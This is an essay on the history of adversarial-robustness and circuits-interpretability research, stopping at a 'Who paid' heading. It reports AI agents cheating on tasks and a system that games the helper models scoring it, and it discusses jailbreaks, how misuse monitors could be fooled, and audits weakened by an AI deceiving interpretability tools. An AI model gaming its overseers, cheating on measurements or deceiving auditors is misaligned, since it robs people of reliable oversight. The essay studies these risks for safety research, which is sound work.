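Nicholas Carlini had opened many talks with the example of an image network that mistook a cat for guacamole. That mistake harms nobody, and in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025) he asked whether anyone actually cared about it and admitted that he didn't. By then much of his field had moved on to language models, which answer questions, write software and increasingly act on a user's behalf.

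Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. If a model could explain how to make a biological weapon, a jailbreak could give that knowledge to someone who would never have acquired it alone. Attackers can also target a model that acts on someone else's behalf. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of an assistant with access to email and shared files, which an attacker might exploit to obtain confidential data.

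Robustness researchers had spent a decade studying whether a system behaves well on the worst input an attacker can find. With language models, the stakes were higher and the best objection to the earlier work was weaker. Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out that a vandal can knock down a stop sign instead of altering it to fool a vision system. But someone without the training to build a weapon may have no easier option than tricking a language model into helping.

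### From Go programs to alignment

FAR.AI used the board game Go to connect robustness to catastrophe. Its researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any person. Training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version. A later attacker won 76 percent of its games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than the roughly 2,000 it needs to be strongly superhuman. After a few games, a Go player on the team adapted the strategy and often beat another leading program with it.

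The researchers had chosen Go because they expected programs built to beat opponents to be unusually hard to exploit. The result was evidence against a common hope in the safety community that AI systems would become robust as they became more capable.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI applied this to alignment. Most plans for aligning a powerful "main" system rely on "helper" systems to train or check it. A helper might, for example, score the main system's answers. Hendrycks and Woodside had warned in 2022 that a system could learn to game such a scorer, but FAR.AI could now point to a superhuman system with exploitable weaknesses. It rated the danger for several kinds of plan:

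| Plan for the main system | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train it to satisfy a model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Have AI systems help people judge its work | Medium | High | High |
| Train it to imitate people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Let an imitator of people consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
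| Audit it with tests or interpretability tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

FAR.AI acknowledged that these ratings are subjective. It also gave a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transformed the world, 45 percent that they would solve it afterwards, and 35 percent that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

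The argument is weakest in its step from Go to alignment. The attacking program could practise against KataGo without limit, and it won only about 3 percent of games against two other Go programs it hadn't practised against. People can also correct a helper during training if they notice the problem in time. But a main system that trains on a helper's scores also gets a great deal of practice, so the argument is strong for the first two plans in the table and weaker for audits.

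Current models sometimes exploit the way people measure their work. The testing company Gray Swan reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In November 2026 the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. FAR.AI's argument starts from this tendency to exploit measurements, though cheating on an ordinary task is very different from deceiving a safety check to cause a disaster.

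One reader objected that people might be glad a powerful system had weaknesses if it ever turned against them. FAR.AI's argument concerns the helper systems, whose weaknesses have no such benefit.

FAR.AI considered ordinary robustness research crowded and slow, and image classification a poor stand-in for powerful AI, so it did not conclude that more people should work on it. It was more excited about alignment methods that would still work when the helper models they relied on had weaknesses. A robustness researcher who accepted FAR.AI's argument had a new reason to worry about catastrophe, but also had reason to change projects.

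### The misuse argument

Aidan O'Gara's forum post *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023) made a simpler case for robustness research, which didn't depend on an AI system having bad aims of its own. People might use AI to cause a catastrophe, most plausibly with a biological weapon, so a model with the necessary knowledge should refuse to help. But attackers could get past the refusals of every leading model, and a decade of robustness research on images suggested that this would be hard to fix.

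Testing a model against a single attack can be misleading. In O'Gara's figures, one kind of attack got harmful answers from Anthropic's Claude 2 in only 2.1 percent of attempts, while another succeeded 61 percent of the time. Similarly, published image defences had often looked strong until someone tried a different attack.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, replied in the comments that companies could prevent such misuse without solving robustness. Redwood had itself used adversarial training to try to make a text system extremely reliable, and had fallen well short. Greenblatt later expanded his reply into a post, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*.

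In the comment, he assumed that a would-be bioterrorist would need hundreds of answers from a model. A company could remove most biology from the training data and offer a separate biology model only to customers who proved their identity. Automated monitors would pass the most suspicious requests to human reviewers, and the company would ban or report anyone it caught. If an attacker needs 100 answers and the company catches each request with a probability of only 5 percent, the chance of catching the attacker in time is

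$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994.$$

The formula assumes that each request carries an independent chance of catching the attacker. An attacker who found one reliable way past the monitors could use it 100 times, and the true chance of catching them would then be much lower. Greenblatt proposed keeping attackers from practising by banning them before they could learn which requests had raised suspicion.

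O'Gara pointed out that the plan still relied on automated monitors, which attackers can also fool. Having people read everything would be expensive. For a subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends ten requests a day, human review would cost $6.25 a month with reviewers paid $5 an hour, or $18.75 with reviewers paid $15. By the end, O'Gara accepted that monitors could probably reach the required 5 percent, and Greenblatt accepted that greater robustness would help, but they still disagreed about how much it was needed.

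Greenblatt also doubted that misuse was the best problem for people who want to do good to work on. Serious misuse would threaten AI companies' business, so the companies had reason to prevent it themselves. Society would also probably notice large-scale cybercrime before the damage became extreme. These pressures make robustness research less neglected, though they don't make the danger smaller.

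Companies have since adopted much of what Greenblatt described. According to Carlini, Anthropic and OpenAI now run automated classifiers on all or most of their traffic to detect attempts to get help with biological weapons. GovAI's August 2026 report *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists data filtering, monitoring and access control alongside training models to refuse and testing them before release.

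Both sides focused mainly on models that companies keep on their own servers. But anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested data filtering on downloadable models of proteins. The filtering removed the targeted abilities and spared others, but further training could sometimes restore the removed abilities.

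O'Gara also expected as many as 10,000 people to work on AI safety later in the decade, and worried that the field's few favoured subjects, mainly mechanistic interpretability and ways to supervise advanced AI, couldn't absorb them. O'Gara wanted robustness to count as safety research and to appear in safety courses, but thought it should make up no more than 5 or 10 percent of safety-focused researchers' work.

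### Two warnings from inside the field

In 2025 two groups of robustness researchers warned that the move to language models might bring another wasted decade. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the new problems were less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate than the old ones.

On CIFAR-10, an attack succeeds if the network gives the wrong label. With a language model, someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and a person without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. It is also unclear what should count as an attack, since an attacker who supplies a harmful text and gets the model to repeat it has learned nothing.

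Attacks on language models are also harder to find automatically than attacks on image models. An attacker can follow the gradient to change an image's pixels by tiny amounts, but words can't change gradually into other words. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people were still better than automated methods at finding a language model's worst failures. Defenders therefore had no equivalent of AutoAttack, the strong automatic attack that image researchers could test against.

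Evaluation was in some ways worse than before language models. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence uses the same judge to block answers, it will get a perfect score even if it lets through harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise. A model that refuses everything will also look perfectly safe. Companies also change their models without telling anyone, so a researcher may be unable to repeat last month's experiment.

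Schwinn and colleagues suggested simpler goals for research. Researchers could study whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or they could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input. They would then know that a successful attack exists, so they could attribute any failure to the attack rather than to the model's robustness. Schwinn and colleagues also called for public leaderboards, and for companies to give researchers access to unchanging versions of their models.

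Robustness researchers took seriously the objection that exercises involving slurs and hidden keys could miss real dangers. People had recently got past the safeguards of leading models just by rewording requests. Automated attacks hadn't found this weakness, and a researcher who did only these exercises might have missed it too.

Carlini had helped organise the bird-or-bicycle contest in 2018 because small-change attacks seemed too narrow. Language models were open to the unrestricted attacks the contest was meant to encourage, but researchers began to miss having a clear rule about how much an attacker could change an input. Rando and colleagues still saw value both in studying real vulnerabilities and in advancing scientific understanding, and they asked researchers to state in each paper which they were trying to do. Catherine Olsson had drawn a similar distinction.

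### How well safeguards hold now

Safeguards have become harder to break, at least at some companies. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Universal jailbreaks work across many kinds of harmful request, and AISI had still found one in every system it had tested.

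FAR.AI's results show a similar change. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reported critical weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, in the first results, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while getting past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. It is encouraging that two models withstood the attacks, but as with CIFAR-10, a better attack could lower their measured robustness.

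Gray Swan measures the chance that one attempt succeeds. For requests about biological weapons, this was 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. These rates are low by the standards of 2023 but may not be low enough. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 24 of them against GPT-6.2 Astra would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a company might ban the attacker first, which is why Greenblatt put so much weight on monitoring.

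The warnings about measurement have held up. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers on the same biology questions. Most scores stayed steady for a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless questions to about 57 percent. The *Artificial Analysis Safety Index*, launched in December 2026, counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

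Leaderboards have therefore returned, but most of them rank companies' products, so students can't submit entries. They can instead attack the products in public contests run by Gray Swan, which has paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 1,179 people succeeded at least once. Gray Swan lists biological weapons and loss of control under the heading "catastrophic risks", so newcomers see the connection to AI safety on the scoreboard, which they never did on RobustBench.

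Newcomers who find a serious flaw may have trouble reporting it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, wrote that researchers still regularly got past companies' safeguards but had no safe and reliable way to tell the companies. Ordinary software security has had safe and reliable ways to report flaws for decades.

### Nicholas Carlini's change of view

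Carlini came to AI from computer security and tended to see software as a tool. Nobody blames a debugger, a program for finding faults in code, when a criminal uses it to find a way into a computer, and Carlini would never have wanted to restrict access to debuggers. Until about 2023 he spent almost all his time on adversarial examples and other attacks on AI systems, such as stealing models and poisoning training data.

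In March 2025 he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, initially for a year. In *Career Update* (2025) he complained that DeepMind's leadership had made it much harder to publish security research. He had considered starting a security nonprofit or becoming a professor, but thought he could do more good at a company where he could influence the design of powerful models before their release. Fear of extinction wasn't among his reasons. He didn't expect AI to match people at everything within two or three years, though he said he was very unsure.

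Eight months later, in *Are large language models worth it?*, he wrote that he now spent about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. He was testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks and looking for ways to stop jailbreaks that might one day help someone make a biological weapon. He still thought of current models as tools, but considered it irresponsible to promise that he would never put a model in the same category as weapons.

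His main reason was how quickly the models had improved. He noted that the best score on a set of difficult science questions had risen from 55 to 92 percent in about a year, although he doubted that the test measured what people thought it did. He couldn't tell whether progress would stall or models would soon be able to do almost anything, and thought researchers should prepare for both. He warned readers that he worked for Anthropic and would gain financially if language models succeeded.

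He was much less persuaded that AI systems might develop harmful aims and kill everyone. He mostly disagreed with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that makes this argument, but urged researchers to answer it with evidence instead of dismissing it as science fiction. He also admitted he didn't know how to do useful research on the problem.

Carlini also mentors at MATS, which trains newcomers to AI safety by pairing them with experienced researchers. His MATS profile lists red-teaming, which is close to his old work, and "scheming and deception". The second is surprising because he said he couldn't research misalignment, but the list may describe the interests of Anthropic's mentors as a group.

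### Whether the field or the technology moved them

Carlini worked on adversarial examples for years before language models became capable, and during those years he would have called the larger dangers of AI science fiction. The field's habits were evidently not enough to change his mind. He attributes the change to what the models can now do, and he began to change his work after they improved.

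But many people saw the same improvement and carried on as before. Carlini gave his warning at a conference on language models, where by his count about 80 percent of the papers aimed to make the models better and only 10 to 20 percent related to safety. The proportions had been about the same the year before. Robustness research may have made the change easier for him, because he already knew how to attack a system and thought in terms of worst cases. Anthropic may have influenced him too, and nothing he has written shows how much each contributed.

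Five of the eight researchers who created RobustBench, including Francesco Croce and Maksym Andriushchenko, helped create JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark for attacks on language models and defences against them. Like RobustBench, it is a shared, open test, but it is applied to harmful requests. Andriushchenko later started a research group on AI safety and alignment in Tübingen. Mądry and Kolter took up their safety roles at OpenAI in the same period. The timing of all these moves fits the change in AI better than any change in the culture of robustness research, but timing alone can't establish the researchers' motives.

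Gleave, by contrast, is probably an example of selection, since he was committed to safety before most robustness researchers turned to language models. He had worked on robustness for a decade by 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, but he co-founded FAR.AI as a safety organisation in 2022. He more recently changed his mind about defences, which he had expected to fail against people trying to do great harm.

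Adversarial robustness seems to have influenced which dangers its researchers took up. Carlini's new projects still involve a human attacker, as his old ones did and as DARPA's programme assumed. Robustness researchers are used to opponents like a criminal who wants help with a weapon, but not to a model with harmful aims of its own. Carlini has left that problem to people who think they know how to study it scientifically.

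## Distill and the Circuits articles

While robustness researchers were competing on CIFAR-10, Chris Olah was trying to build a kind of machine learning research that had no benchmark score. Olah, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", founded the online journal Distill in 2017. It was meant to give academic standing to research on what happens inside neural networks. The Clarity team, which he led at OpenAI, did this kind of research and later used Distill to publish the Circuits articles, a series of close studies of small parts of one image network.

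### Olah's plan for the field

The fullest account of the plan is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments.

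Olah complained that machine learning researchers mostly chase higher benchmark scores by trial and error, without learning what their tools are doing. Universities reward this because they hire people based on their papers, and a new best score is the usual way to get a conference paper. He wanted researchers to make progress by understanding their systems, and wanted a large part of the field simply to catalogue what networks contain.

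Olah thought interpretability would make advanced AI safer, mainly because people could inspect a system before using it and discard it if it had learned something dangerous. It could also help them design systems deliberately and foresee failures. During training, they could judge a system's reasoning as well as its answers, though the system might learn only to make its reasoning look right. His most speculative idea was "microscope AI", in which people would study what a network had learned and act on it themselves instead of building AI that acts in the world. He doubted that this could compete with AI agents.

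One of his arguments is that the research might make people worry. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see nothing wrong with a bigger pile. After watching an engineer analyse one bridge properly, they would notice if nobody had analysed the next. Similarly, researchers who understood part of a network might become alarmed at how much they didn't understand. The work itself would convert them, without anyone having to mention extinction, but Hubinger gave no example of this happening to anyone.

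Olah expected researchers to be attracted at first by things other than the risk of catastrophe, so interpretability could appeal to curious scientists who had never thought about that risk. They could do the work without the huge computers that only a few companies own, and early results should come easily. Interpretability also had the traditional virtues of science, which many people find motivating. He hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to trace circuits in living things and how much evidence claims about those circuits need. They would get funding, much easier experiments and plenty of results that nobody had published yet.

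The plan carried a risk that robustness research mostly lacked, because people who understand networks better may also build more powerful ones. Olah accepted this risk and bet that the benefits would outweigh it.

### A journal for work without scores

In *Distill* (2017), Nielsen announced the journal's launch and complained that most academic journals were "stuck in the early 1900s". Distill articles were web pages, ideally ones where readers could change a diagram or run the code. Two days later, Olah and Shan Carter published *Research Debt* (2017), an essay that compares a research subject to a mountain newcomers must climb. Each researcher adds stones to the top, which makes the climb longer. Distill was meant to reward people who made a subject easier to learn.

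Hubinger described the journal as an "adapter" between this style of research and the usual way academics are judged. It had peer review and formal citations, so a university could count its articles as publications. Olah, who has no undergraduate degree, knew how much outside approval can help. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled that the adults in his life "totally came around" to his plans once he received $100,000 to pursue them.

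Funding from donors concerned with AI safety was involved from the start. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* records a grant of $25,000 in March 2017 towards a $125,000 fund for clear explanations. The other donors were Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy estimated only a 10 percent chance that the prize would not go ahead without its help. It hoped to meet researchers who thought and wrote clearly about machine learning, and expected that they might also be more open to thinking about risks from advanced AI. Its short descriptions of the later robustness grants did not mention a similar plan to find receptive people.

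In its first progress report, Distill (2018) reported 12 papers, more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. It had received 59 entries for the prize but had not yet awarded it. Reviewers asked whether an article advanced the discussion among researchers, explained its subject extremely well and was open about its weaknesses. Articles did not have to beat an earlier score, but Distill warned authors that a good one often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

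### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The Circuits series began in March 2020. Its main subject was InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories and has about 10,000 neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it and produces one number, its activation. On the series page, Distill proposed going through the whole network "neuron by neuron" to see whether a group of people could understand it.

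Many researchers doubted that single neurons meant anything. Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013 that random combinations of neurons seemed just as meaningful. Almost everyone accepted that the first layer of an image network detects edges, while claims about neurons that detect ears or faces were much more controversial. Claims about neurons that detect curves fell between these two, which made curves a useful case.

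In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in a neural network layer called 3b. Each seemed to respond to curves facing a particular way. These neurons had formed while the network learned to classify photographs, though nobody had trained it to find curves.

The team first had a program adjust an image's pixels to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they set the program to produce varied images. Everything in such an image is there because it raises the activation, so this was evidence that the curve itself caused the response.

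Extreme images may not show how a neuron responds to ordinary ones, so "Curve Detectors" also examined neuron 379's responses to photographs. The neuron was active for only 11 percent of them. Clear curves facing the right way activated it most strongly, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned activated it more weakly. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and his labels broadly matched them.

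Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the team worked out how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed and turned the contributions into pictures, which showed curves.

The team drew its own curves because photographs aren't labelled with the angle and radius of each curve. These simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which strengthened as the team rounded the corners.

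The team also rotated images and measured how all ten neurons responded. As one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose, and together they covered most directions. Neurons that respond to curves facing two ways partly filled the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve detectors in the same network by looking at combinations of neurons. Repeating the work took care because one software library's copy of the network differed slightly from the original, and this significantly changed the copy's behaviour.

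The drawings also revealed a weakness familiar from robustness research. Barely visible changes to a curve moved the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues suggested attacking single neurons to learn how adversarial examples work, since these neurons are close enough to the input for a researcher to follow every step.

### Reading the weights and building a copy

These tests treated the neurons mostly as black boxes. The team then examined the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. A neuron's activation a depends on the activations x of the neurons before it:

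$$a = \max\left(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

Here w stands for the weights and b is a fixed number. Suppose a neuron receives input from three detectors of short curves, placed along an arc. Each input has a weight of 2, and b is −3. If the whole arc is present and each detector has an activation of 1, the neuron's activation is 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3. If only one piece is present, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1 and the activation is 0. The neuron therefore responds to the whole arc but not to a single piece of it.

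The real curve detectors work in much the same way on a larger scale. Each is connected to an earlier, simpler curve detector by a grid of 25 weights, one for each position. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) displays these grids as pictures, in which the positive weights form a curve. The team concluded that the later neuron checks for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Earlier detectors for curves facing the opposite way have negative weights, so they suppress the response. The pattern turns with the direction of the detector, so someone who understands one of the ten already understands much about the rest. In the next layer, neurons that respond to circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected. The team acknowledged that it didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

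The hardest test was to build the circuit from scratch. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Olah and Cammarata chose about 50,000 weights by hand, following their own description of how the network combines edges into lines, lines into short curves and short curves into longer ones. They then showed the same drawings to the original network and the hand-built one. The hand-built neurons gave roughly the same responses as the original ones across a range of angles and radii, but handled colour and texture less well.

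A copy built from a badly mistaken description probably wouldn't have worked, so the working copy is better evidence than another striking picture. It shows that the described method can detect curves, but not whether InceptionV1 also does something else.

Other neurons respond to several unrelated features. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated features, the single weight between them may represent 25 different connections. Olah and colleagues called such neurons a major challenge for the whole approach.

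### Induction heads

Olah later moved to Anthropic, where his group applied the same approach to language models. These models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Their attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Olah's group used the name "induction head" for an attention head that helps a model continue repeated sequences. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An earlier head has added to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries a record of "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head uses that record to find "sat" and makes it more likely as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never appeared together in training.

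*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might explain most of a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. The researchers followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads formed early, just as this ability suddenly improved. When they changed a model's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement moved too. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the ability.

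Olsson and colleagues considered their evidence strong for small, simplified models but mainly correlational for large ones. Later work has supported part of their account. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all the induction heads in two small language models reduced their predictions of artificial sequences to chance level, though a third, larger model still did slightly better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a simplified model to explain why the heads form, and found that the training time they need grows with the square of the length of the text.

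### What newcomers learned

Anyone could join the Circuits discussion channel on the chat service Slack, and people who didn't know where to start could ask for a small project. The channel had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* came out and more than 600 by January 2021, though many of them may have only read the discussion.

Those who did take part could learn to study one object for a long time. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve detectors in a week and instead spent months on them. They had worried that ten neurons were too narrow a subject for a paper, but came to think a complete study would fill a book. They also showed how to build a case from several imperfect tests, each making up for a weakness in another. Because Distill demanded clear writing, an outsider could follow the argument and disagree with a particular step.

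Neuroscientists contributed, but mainly as advisers. *Zoom In* thanks about a dozen, including Brian Wandell. He had stressed the importance of studying neurons in families and had challenged the team for not using tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against a property such as the angle of a curve. Their help was useful, but it fell short of the career changes Olah had hoped for.

Newcomers could not get a quick, public verdict on whether they were right. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that interpretability researchers had no shared way to judge their work. Some wanted a benchmark, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Olah's team preferred to make small claims about a network that an experiment could prove false, as biologists do. For instance, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

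This standard left a lot to judgement. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted neuron 379's responses by strength, images that Cammarata had labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling mistakes or noisy images, and its pictures did show faint curves that he had missed. The explanation is plausible, but nobody had said beforehand what percentage would count against the theory. The people who proposed the theory also designed most of the tests, and the same arrangement had led many robustness researchers to overrate their own defences.

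Gabriel Goh, another member of the Clarity team, suggested a stricter standard in the comments on Hubinger's post. He proposed that an understandable version of a network should be able to replace the original without any loss of accuracy. That would give researchers a number to aim for, but copying ten curve detectors was very far from copying the whole network.

The daily work also didn't require anyone to think about catastrophe. The main text of *Zoom In* compares neural networks to cells under a microscope and doesn't mention dangerous AI. A newcomer could spend months studying curve detectors without becoming worried about AI, just as a robustness researcher could spend months on CIFAR-10. Olah noted that not everyone in the circle around Distill shared his views on safety.

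Newcomers might still have met people who were worried. The acknowledgements in *Zoom In* name Hubinger, Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Dewey, who had investigated the Distill grant for Open Philanthropy. They also name Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples, and Tom Brown, who helped organise the bird-or-bicycle contest. Some of the same people had ties to both fields, so contact with worried people can't by itself explain why the fields developed differently.

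By 2022, writing on circuits discussed safety more openly. Olsson and colleagues began their paper with the safety problems of language models, and warned that dangerous behaviour might appear as suddenly in training as induction heads do. Because much of their method came from earlier studies of image networks, this openness seems to have come from the people involved, their employer and the growing power of the models rather than from the practice of studying circuits. Discussing safety later became normal in the mechanistic interpretability community.

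### The auditing game

Olah's team did have an idea for a test that a researcher could clearly fail. In the auditing game, one researcher secretly changes a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the changed network and has to identify the change. They may use interpretability tools but may not look at examples of the network's mistakes.

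The game avoids the main weakness of the curve studies because someone knows the right answer in advance, so an elegant explanation of the wrong fault still loses. It also gives interpretability researchers an opponent, as attacks do in robustness research, and suits the purpose Olah considered most important, finding a dangerous fault before anyone uses the system.

Success would still be limited evidence, because a fault that a person adds on purpose may be easier to find than one that develops during training. Hubinger also pointed out that an audit is much less reliable if the AI is actively trying to deceive the auditor's tools, which is one of the situations safety researchers fear most.

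It is unclear how well the early players of auditing games did. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, was still asking when he reviewed Hubinger's post more than a year later. Filan also doubted that anyone could inspect large networks by hand. Ten neurons had taken months, and InceptionV1 has a thousand times as many. Cammarata and colleagues addressed this kind of worry in their article, saying that the basic function of most families of neurons is easy to see and only the details take months. Whether the basics are enough depends on the fault, since a rare and dangerous behaviour might be hidden in the details. Later researchers turned auditing games into more formal tests.

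### Why Distill stopped

In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break, which has since become indefinite. The editors no longer believed in the idea behind the journal, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and publication in Distill didn't persuade conservative ones. They had also concluded that the main obstacles to producing articles like Distill's were the shortage of people with both scientific and design skills and the time the work took, rather than the lack of a journal.

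Distill's editors were volunteers with other jobs. They had often spent 50 hours or more improving an early article before deciding whether to accept it, and being both mentor and judge was hard on them and on the authors. They officially stopped promising mentorship in 2018, but every article still needed a lot of help. Some critics thought it looked corrupt for a journal to publish so many articles by its own editors, so the editors held back some work they believed was good. Several people burned out. The editors recommended that most authors publish on their own websites instead.

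This was the editors' judgement, and they had no figures on whether a Distill article helped anyone get a job. But their conclusion deserves weight because they had more reason than anyone to believe that the journal worked. Their conclusion was only about the journal. The research continued, and Olah's group at Anthropic published its study of induction heads as a web article in much the same style.

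Universities and conferences have since accepted some of what Distill was trying to promote. ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* invites posts that explain or reinterpret earlier research, and the 2025 conference included in-person presentations of accepted posts. In November 2025, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) introduced a web format with interactive figures. Distill may not have caused either change, and both came too late for people deciding whether to study circuits in 2020.

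At that time, the work depended on people who could do without the usual rewards. OpenAI employed the Clarity team, and the journal relied on unpaid work. Filan thought that ambitious researchers could still get more reward for their effort elsewhere in machine learning. This probably selected for people who were already very curious about networks, or already worried about what AI might do, because they had a reason to accept less reward. A doctoral student who mainly needed publications would have done better to submit a defence to RobustBench.

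## The mechanistic interpretability community and its open concern with catastrophe

By the time Distill stopped publishing in 2021, Olah's group had begun to study language models. Many people followed, and within about two years they had their own forums, training programmes and funders. They talked openly about the possibility that AI would kill everyone, and many had taken up interpretability to help prevent it. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the community's history. Both were studying language models before most of the newcomers arrived, so they write from the earlier researchers' perspective, but they discussed the paper with Olah and with Neel Nanda, a leading figure among the newcomers.

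### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

| Meaning | Research that counts |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal steps inside a network between its input and its output |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's insides |
| Narrow cultural | Any work by the mechanistic interpretability community |
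| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research |

Suppose a researcher notices that one neuron is usually active when a model reads French. That finding counts as mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense. To meet the narrow technical sense, the researcher would also have to change the neuron's activity and show that this changes what the model does.

The narrow cultural meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" depends on who did the work. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by how their lead authors had entered the field, so two teams could run the same experiment and only one would count as mechanistic. In his popular guide to the field, Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that the work "feels distinct". He classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper he credited with the technique. In activation patching, researchers copy part of a network's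 activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

The split between the two groups was partly an accident. Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for image networks, to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Circuits were new to image researchers, but language researchers had published studies of their models' insides since at least 2016, had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018, and had their own track at their main conference by 2020. When Olah's group moved to language models in 2021, others in the field already had similar goals and methods, but many of the people who followed the group didn't know this.

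### How people joined

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They were often drawn by the argument that language models threatened human existence and that understanding them could reduce the threat. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, chat servers, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or at invitation-only workshops. Readers who went to those forums for the latest work on attention heads also found long arguments about extinction. Student societies at many elite universities discussed both subjects over meals.

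The mentoring programme MATS became one of the main ways into the field. It tells applicants that machine learning experience is helpful but not required, and that many successful fellows come from subjects such as mathematics and physics. In the winter of 2023–24 it accepted 63 of 429 applicants.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that each of those scholars wrote a research plan, which former scholars marked out of 100. The plan could earn 20 points for its account of the danger, 40 for explaining how the project would help to reduce it, and 40 for the planned work itself. More than half the marks were therefore for explaining why the research mattered, which nobody had to do to enter a network on RobustBench.

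The main achievement of the open approach was that the scholars knew what the work was for before they settled on a problem, whereas many robustness students encountered the problem first.

### Who paid

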